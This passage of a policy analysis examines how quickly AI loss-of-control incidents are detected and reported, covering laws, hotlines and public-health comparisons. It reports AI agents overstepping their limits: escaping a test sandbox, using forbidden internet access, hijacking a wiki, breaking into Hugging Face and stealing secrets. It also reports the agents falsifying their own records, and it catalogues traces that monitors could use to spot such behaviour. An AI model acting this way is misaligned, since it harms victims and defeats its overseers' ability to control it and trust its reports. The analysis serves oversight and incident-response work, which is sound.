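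The study draws on existing research and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security, weapons non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The interviewees spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows researchers to use what people say without naming them. The study considers two kinds of loss of control, one in which an agent escapes and acquires resources for itself, and another in which an agent that an institution has properly deployed goes beyond its intended limits. Bollinger and colleagues give priority to the second because current systems already have the abilities it requires.

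They identify 12 traces that such systems might leave, and rate how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
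| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system | Low, but high with a regulator's powers | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
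| Weak security at suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in agents' infrastructure, such as a favoured cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The study prefers three methods. The first is to collect users' published conversations with AI systems and search them for deception or disobedience. The second is to use public records of domain names, security certificates and hosting to detect when a system makes unexpected connections or copies itself. The third is to compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

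The second method includes the lead that interviewees considered most promising, which is unusual traffic to the computers that run AI models. An advanced agent usually has to send each step of its reasoning to such a computer, and a few cloud companies own most of them, so this traffic could reveal an agent that nobody meant to be running. Bollinger and colleagues write that all three methods can work without help from AI developers or national security agencies. That seems too optimistic for the second method, because the public cannot see the traffic. Bollinger and colleagues themselves place this method close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and call for cloud companies to share data with independent monitors.

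Traffic of this kind would also have revealed little about OpenAI's stray agents, which were discovered through their activity elsewhere. OpenAI was deliberately running them on its own models, so an observer would have expected their requests to those models.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open-source methods alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most useful records. Outsiders can see even less if an agent runs entirely on somebody's own computer. The researchers also could not check their framework against a real loss of control, because nobody had yet confirmed one.

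The cases that emerged later allow a rough check of the study's predictions. As it expected, outsiders used public information to find agents, and did so long after the event. But they relied mostly on notes and requests that the agents had left on other people's websites, not on users' transcripts. The agents on the wiki had no users to publish a transcript. They did show the trace that the study rated lowest, inhuman speed, with thousands of edits a week on a dormant site. Such speed is a poor way to tell an AI agent from an ordinary spam program, but it is a good reason to read what the program is writing.

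The study focuses mainly on the gap between testing a model before release and monitoring how it behaves in an institution afterwards. The AWS outage fits that description, but most of the other incidents in the table happened during training or testing. Monitoring designed for released products would have missed their causes, though it might have detected their effects on public websites.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory has collected

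The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already uses the first of the three methods. It searches for publicly shared conversations with AI systems and records those that show scheming, deception or similar behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues report that it has documented hundreds of incidents in real use, which they treat as early signs of the behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, not as confirmed losses of control.

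The collection covers how released models treat ordinary users, which developers' test reports leave out. It could also show a new kind of behaviour appearing with many users at once, before any developer mentions it. But it depends on users noticing the behaviour and deciding to post it, so it misses cases where an AI system successfully deceives the user. People may also post more when the subject is in the news, and some may edit or invent conversations. Nobody can calculate a rate from the hundreds of incidents without knowing how many conversations took place.

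### Getting warnings to someone who can act

The German wiki's moderator had the evidence on 2 June, two weeks before the busiest period began, but nothing in it showed which company to contact. A public contact at each AI developer would help only victims who could identify the developer. A single shared address would avoid this problem if each developer agreed to check its records against incoming reports. Developers could also label their test agents' web requests with a contact and a code for the test. If an agent reached a site through a service like urlquery, the site would not receive the labels, but urlquery would.

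Cloud companies could fill part of this gap. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the suspected agent edits to the wiki came from Microsoft Azure addresses. The wiki's owner could see those addresses, and Microsoft could have looked up which customer was using them, but it could not have told from the traffic alone that the customer had forbidden its agents to write to websites. A complaint from the moderator would have alerted the customer to the edits, provided that Microsoft passed it on to someone there who understood it.

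Near-miss reports could reveal a pattern before an attack succeeds. The first attempted hack in the urlquery data came 26 days before the attempt on the Australian institute. If the first target had noticed it and reported it to a body that collected such attempts, other data providers could have had more than three weeks' warning. However, failed attacks on public websites are so common that a report would be useless without some sign that an AI agent was involved. Developers can identify an agent's involvement more easily, so near-miss reporting would probably work best if it started with them. Google's decision not to publish the May break-ins suggests that developers will also need a clear rule about what to report, because a company can always find reasons to call its own case minor.

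Staff sometimes know about a problem before their employer acts on it. An internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff knew about the agents' message board on 27 June. Somebody might have connected the two observations if these staff had been able to raise concerns directly with senior safety staff, outside the project that was running the test. Leaks to journalists come later and mostly make publication happen sooner. Willison presumes that a tip prompted the newspaper's questions to Google, but by then Google had known about the break-ins since July.

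The fastest improvement may come from companies sharing what they find. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days, and Irregular had told OpenAI about a similar case by 29 July. Companies can also share indicators that let others search for the same activity, such as an internet address, a file name or a phrase that agents use in their notes. Azure addresses would be a poor indicator because so many innocent customers use them, and the text of the notes would be better. Transluce has published its urlquery data for others to search.

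Indicators help only victims that still have logs from the time of the incident. By the time the German wiki became public on 4 September, a website that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted its records of an agent's visit in May.

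## Whether late discovery or slow notification costs more time

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents within deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. Nearly all of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that takes three months to learn of one, as Anthropic did with its earliest case, can still meet them.

### What starts each clock

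One of the two sets of reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These are upper limits, counted from the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so these deadlines have little practical effect yet.

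The other set already applies and covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, adds deadlines of 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it notices that something is wrong.

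California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours.

The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

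| Duty | Time allowed | Clock starts when the organisation | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Becomes aware of the incident | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, for companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Since January 2026 |
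| California's SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovers the danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | 24 hours | Becomes aware of the incident | Yes, through national laws |

Suppose a company discovers a stray agent after 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage. A 15-day deadline would require it to notify the authorities by day 137, and a 24-hour deadline by day 123. The stricter deadline cuts the longest lawful delay by about 10%. Both deadlines start at discovery, so neither limits the first 122 days, and neither takes effect if the company never looks for the agent.

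A reporting deadline that starts at discovery may discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a search of old logs can create a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessment finds, and no law sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

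A deadline tied to the calendar avoids this problem, and SB 53 already contains one. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This duty covers risk assessments, not searches for incidents. A similar duty to search the logs every quarter, and to report even when the search finds nothing, would limit the time before discovery to about three months for anything the search could detect.

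### Why the July intrusion triggered no report in California

The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's reporting deadline. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm at least as serious as a bodily injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena explain that this deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They thought in July that the intrusion might meet some of these conditions but probably not all, and that the increased risk would be the hardest to establish.

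The evidence of deception has become stronger since Snow spoke, because the researchers from METR and Redwood Research have now published their finding that agents falsified some of their own records. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason for the exemption, that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This seems too broad, since the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed ExploitGym runs to measure hacking. But a developer would still need to show the risk of catastrophe before it had a duty to report, and the investigation that would establish that risk often comes after the report.

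It is also unclear whether the EU's duties covered the attack. These duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the European policy institute cep asks the Commission to clarify how it treats incidents involving such models. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, so OpenAI could not rely on this exemption for the whole attack.

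If the laws had applied, they would have allowed OpenAI to disclose its role later than it did. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July. A five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, 24 days after the break-in.

The result changes if the five-day deadline runs from when the first employee knew something. On-call staff learned on 27 June that agents were using the software store to move through OpenAI's network. The deadline would then have been 2 July, nine days before the break-in. A report by that date could have reached someone who would have stopped the test. But the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, so a law that requires reports only after harm would not have applied.

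OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of dangerous abilities even when nobody has been harmed. Such a rule could start the reporting clock weeks earlier.

### Which authorities heard about the intrusion

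Hugging Face went to law enforcement first, reporting the attack by 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. A 4 August letter from State Attorneys General (2026) identifies the agency as the FBI.

OpenAI's own reports are harder to date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that the company briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. According to Chee (2026), European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, so the officials presumably meant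 before OpenAI announced its role.

| Authority | Who told it | When |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Hugging Face | By 16 July |
| Trump administration | OpenAI | Before the announcement of 21 July, according to an unnamed source |
| European Commission | OpenAI | Before OpenAI's role became public, according to officials |
| Michael Kratsios | Not stated | By 23 July |

If these accounts are right, both governments heard nine or ten days after the break-in, but within about a day of OpenAI making the connection. A company that had a reason to call Washington and Brussels apparently did so, without using any special channel.

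The record of OpenAI's contact with authorities is incomplete. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the spokesperson did not name them. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, notes that OpenAI's written reply to earlier questions also names no agency. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the American think tank IAPS, asks whether OpenAI had rules for when to inform the government and whether it followed them. OpenAI's technical report does not answer either question, although the company plans to specify who decides on notifying affected parties.

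Some of the smaller victims waited longer. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 July that it was still finding accounts that its agents had used at other services, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. For those owners, at least part of the delay after 20 July was the time OpenAI took to discover that they were victims.

State authorities seem to have depended on the news. The attorneys general based their letter on "facts already in the public record" and asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

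### How fast governments have warned each other

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, but no public record shows how it performs. Earlier lines between governments suggest that transmitting a message takes little time but that people can add long delays.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyberattacks over the communications link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which staff operate around the clock. On 7 October 2016 the Obama administration publicly blamed the Russian government for interfering in the American election, but it did not use the link to warn Moscow about the interference until 31 October. A faster link would not have shortened that delay of more than three weeks.

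Beijing has not always answered Washington's calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that American calls on a hotline to China had gone unanswered for hours. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both cases involved political and military disputes, in which one side may gain by not answering. Beijing would have a much stronger reason to take a call warning that an American model is loose in Chinese hospitals.

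Governments can also share the reports that companies send them. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. However, some American state laws restrict what a state may share about companies' internal use of AI. A report about an unreleased model could therefore reach a state agency that lacks the expertise to judge it and cannot legally share it with the federal government.

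### Timing each stage in public health

The 7-1-7 target for public health, which specialists proposed in 2021, includes the time before an outbreak is discovered. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete a first set of response measures within 7 days of notification. Investigators estimate the date of emergence afterwards, much as Mandiant estimates when an intruder got in. A country that takes more than 7 days to detect an outbreak misses the target even if it then reports the outbreak within an hour.

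*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner et al., 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days from emergence | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day from detection | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response | 7 days from notification | 20 of 41 (49%) |
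| All three | | 11 of 41 (27%) |

Countries met the notification target most often, even though it was by far the tightest. This fits the claim that passing on a warning seldom takes most of the time. But they missed the response target slightly more often than the detection target, so the study does not support prioritizing detection above everything else.

Of the study's 41 bottlenecks in detection, 25 were in health facilities, where somebody has to suspect an unusual disease before anyone tests for it. Of the 17 in notification, 14 were at the level of districts, states or provinces, between the clinic and the national authority. Response had 56, and the most widespread problem there was getting money, staff and supplies, which accounted for 19. Notification thus had the fewest bottlenecks, and they were the most concentrated at one level, which may make them the easiest to fix.

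Outbreaks are an imperfect guide to AI incidents. The notification in the study went to authorities inside the same country, and notifying them is easier than warning a rival government. Like the dwell-time figures, the study leaves out events that nobody detected.

OpenAI's July incident would have missed the 7-1-7 target of detection within seven days, since detection took 11.5 days from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about a day after the alert, which roughly meets the one-day notification target. It shut down most work with the models involved within three days of that contact, but found a remaining copy after nine days. An AI version of 7-1-7 would need much shorter time limits for an agent that can break into a company in three days, but it could still count from the start of the incident.

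### Zero notification delay in the July case

The point-of-no-return model can be used to compare the two remedies. The defender is in time if *D* + *N* + *R* is less than *L*, the time until the point of no return.

Suppose that stopping the harm had required a warning to reach people outside OpenAI. The detection delay, *D*, was 276 hours, counted from 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI took roughly 48 more hours to go from its alert to a public announcement, so the time for notification and decision, *N*, is 48 hours. I assume a response time, *R*, of 6 hours, about as long as OpenAI's staff took to begin stopping the tests after the alert. The total is 330 hours.

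With no notification delay, the total would have been 282 hours. Halving the detection delay instead would have cut it to 192 hours. If the alert had come after 52 hours, the latest that fits OpenAI's claim about its new monitors, the total would have been 106 hours.

| Point of no return | *L* in hours | As it happened (330) | No notification delay (282) | Detection delay halved (192) | Alert after 52 hours (106) |
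|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leak of Hugging Face's credentials | 76.5 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 88 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Download of source code | 121 | Too late | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Invented: 10 days | 240 | Too late | Too late | In time | In time |
| Invented: 12.5 days | 300 | Too late | In time | In time | In time |
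| Invented: 15 days | 360 | In time | In time | In time | In time |

Eliminating the notification delay changes the outcome only if *L* is between 282 and 330 hours, while halving the detection delay changes it for any *L* between 192 and 330 hours. Each range is as wide as the time saved, which is 48 hours for notification and 138 for detection. Halving the detection delay therefore matters over a wider range in July simply because detection took so much longer than notification. Counting from 26 May increases the detection delay to about 1,290 hours and leaves the notification range at 48 hours.

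Slow notification matters more once detection improves. If an alert comes after 52 hours and notification takes another 48, the warning still arrives too late to prevent the first leak. Eliminating the notification delay would bring the total to 58 hours and protect the credentials. If OpenAI's new monitors work as well as the company claims, slow notification could decide the outcome of the next such case.

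In the actual incident, OpenAI could have stopped the harm without warning anybody, because the agents ran on its own machines. Notification matters most when the party that notices an incident cannot stop it alone.

### Staff who had already seen the alert

The 276-hour figure does not account for what people at OpenAI knew before July. A critic could reasonably say that OpenAI had detected the problem by 27 June, when on-call staff advised letting the test continue, and that the rest of the delay was a failure of judgement.

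The comparison with diplomacy holds whichever label is used. A direct line to Brussels or Beijing would not have changed the advice on 27 June, because the staff did not think they had anything to report. But the label affects what a company should spend money on. Another sensor would have helped little in June, whereas a rule requiring a second team to review the decision might have prevented the July attack.

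A duty to report to an outside body could force such a review, because somebody would have to write down what the agents had done and why it was acceptable, but the duty would need a low threshold. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises draft guidance in which the Commission describes an "incident" as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, particularly one with actual or potential negative consequences. Agents that turn a software store into a message board would fit that description. But the AI Act requires a report only for a serious incident, so meeting the broad definition does not by itself create a duty to report.

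### Victims who cannot switch off the agents

Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intrusion but a week to learn who was running the agents. During that week, it could keep the agents out of its own network but could not stop them elsewhere.

This is an exception to the argument, and it applies to any victim of somebody else's agents. Slow notification did little further damage to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. It would matter much more if the same agents were attacking fifty companies in turn, because a quick call from the first victim to the developer could protect the other forty-nine.

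Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, but the public record contains no sign that the report led anyone to OpenAI. To trace the incident there, the police would have needed a way to ask every major developer to check its records. Earlier detection at OpenAI would also have avoided the delay, because OpenAI would not have needed the victim to tell it that its agents had left the sandbox.

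### Those who know and stay silent

Discovering an incident does little to help others if the discoverer doesn't tell them. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government didn't announce it until the evening of 28 April, nearly three days later. By then, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

AI developers have also been slow to disclose. The wiki figures in the table are based on the assumption that OpenAI had found the agents on the German wiki by 22 June, when the edits largely stopped.

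| Incident | Start to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July intrusion, counted from 8 July | 11.5 days | About 2 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| AISI's hacking test | About 3 days | 7 days |
| German wiki | 29 days at most | 74 days at least |

In two of the four cases, public disclosure took longer than discovery. This comparison could make the companies look slower than they were, because they may have told governments before the public. In the wiki case, The Next Web reports that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but the Commission's spokesperson would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

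The days after discovery probably caused less direct harm than the days before it, because the agents had usually stopped by then. But when one company is slow to disclose an incident, it can prolong incidents at other companies by delaying their detection. If OpenAI had announced the wiki takeover in late June, and Anthropic had searched its logs then as it did after the July announcement, Anthropic would have found its earliest break-in about a month sooner.

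Having a hotline does not ensure that a government or company will use it. Penalties may help, and since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other remedy is independent detection. Sweden learned of Chernobyl from its own instruments, and outside researchers revealed the German wiki. Better detection at home is therefore more useful where the other side may stay silent, though it works only for incidents that leave traces the detecting side can observe.

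### When agreement takes weeks

Suppose a dangerous model is running in data centres in several countries, and their governments need three weeks to agree on shutting it down. *N* is then 504 hours and, with the other July figures, the total is 786 hours. Instant detection would reduce the total to 510 hours and instant agreement would reduce it to 282, so diplomacy is clearly the main source of delay in this kind of emergency.

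It is hard to say how common such emergencies will be. No confirmed incident in 2026 has required joint action, and in each case where investigators have identified the operator, one organisation could stop the agents by shutting down its own machines. Joint action becomes necessary if an agent copies itself abroad, if thieves run stolen weights in another country, or if many separate systems interact in a way that nobody controls.

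*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides these severe cases into adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against attempts to stop it, and accidental ones, which arise from the way systems interact. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends responses that escalate in steps, from isolating particular systems to denying the AI computing power and, in the worst case, shutting down electricity. The middle level already includes a coordinated international response. Officials would have to authorise each step, and governments that had never discussed the steps could easily spend three weeks on them.

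Governments can do much of that work in advance. Two governments could agree now on who may order a shutdown, what evidence the other side will accept and which first steps either may take without asking. They would still argue about the particular case, but they would have less to settle. Governments can also contain an incident before they reach a final settlement, as Hugging Face did when it blocked the agents a week before it knew who had sent them.

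A temporary measure has to stay in place until the cause is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment earlier restores the original danger. The warning fits what happened in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the software store and agents escaped again within two days.

### Incidents faster than any alert

Some losses of control may happen faster than people can decide how to respond. If an agent can copy a model's weights in 10 minutes, a warning that reaches an official in 30 minutes is useless, and so is a direct line between governments. Spending on either would be a mistake if every serious incident were this fast.

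For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes an automatic circuit-breaker, like the halts that stop trading when share prices fall too far. Engineers install it beforehand, and it acts without waiting for approval. Gruetzemacher argues that companies and governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. That seems more plausible for a single company than for several countries, because each government would have to accept that a machine might cut off its services by mistake.

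The paper does not cover detection, but a circuit-breaker must be triggered by a detector that is very fast and rarely wrong. Work on monitoring therefore still matters for these incidents, though the circuit-breaker removes the time people would take to read an alert and call each other. Diplomacy would help before the incident, by settling who bears the losses from a false alarm.

### Agreements that would speed up discovery

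The strongest case for diplomacy may be that it can shorten the detection delay itself. Scott Bessent describes a line between the United States and China that each side would use to warn the other about its own models. That requires the side whose model is loose to notice first. In July the victim noticed first, so governments could agree to use the line for questions as well as warnings.

Suppose a Chinese hospital finds unfamiliar AI agents in its network. The Chinese government could send the US government the agents' internet addresses and a few of their notes, and ask whether an American company is running them. The US government would pass the question to the major developers, who would have agreed to search their logs within a few hours. An American company might then learn about its agents days before its own monitors raised an alert.

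A similar arrangement inside the United States could have helped in July. If Hugging Face had been able to ask every developer about the agents when it cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI had recognised them as its own at once, OpenAI would have known almost six days before its alert. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face's source code, but it would have given OpenAI time to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents stole 956 of OpenAI's own secrets.

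Governments might be reluctant to ask, because a question reveals that an intruder got in and something about how the victim noticed, and the other side could use both. The question may also sound like an accusation. An agreement could limit what a question must contain and state that neither asking nor answering implies fault. Companies would want protection too, because a truthful answer could expose them to lawsuits.

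Confidentiality agreements under the AI Act would help more modestly. The Commission now receives reports from companies whose agents may have visited websites all over the world. If the agreements let it pass the indicators to other governments within a day or two, the websites' owners could search their logs before deleting them.
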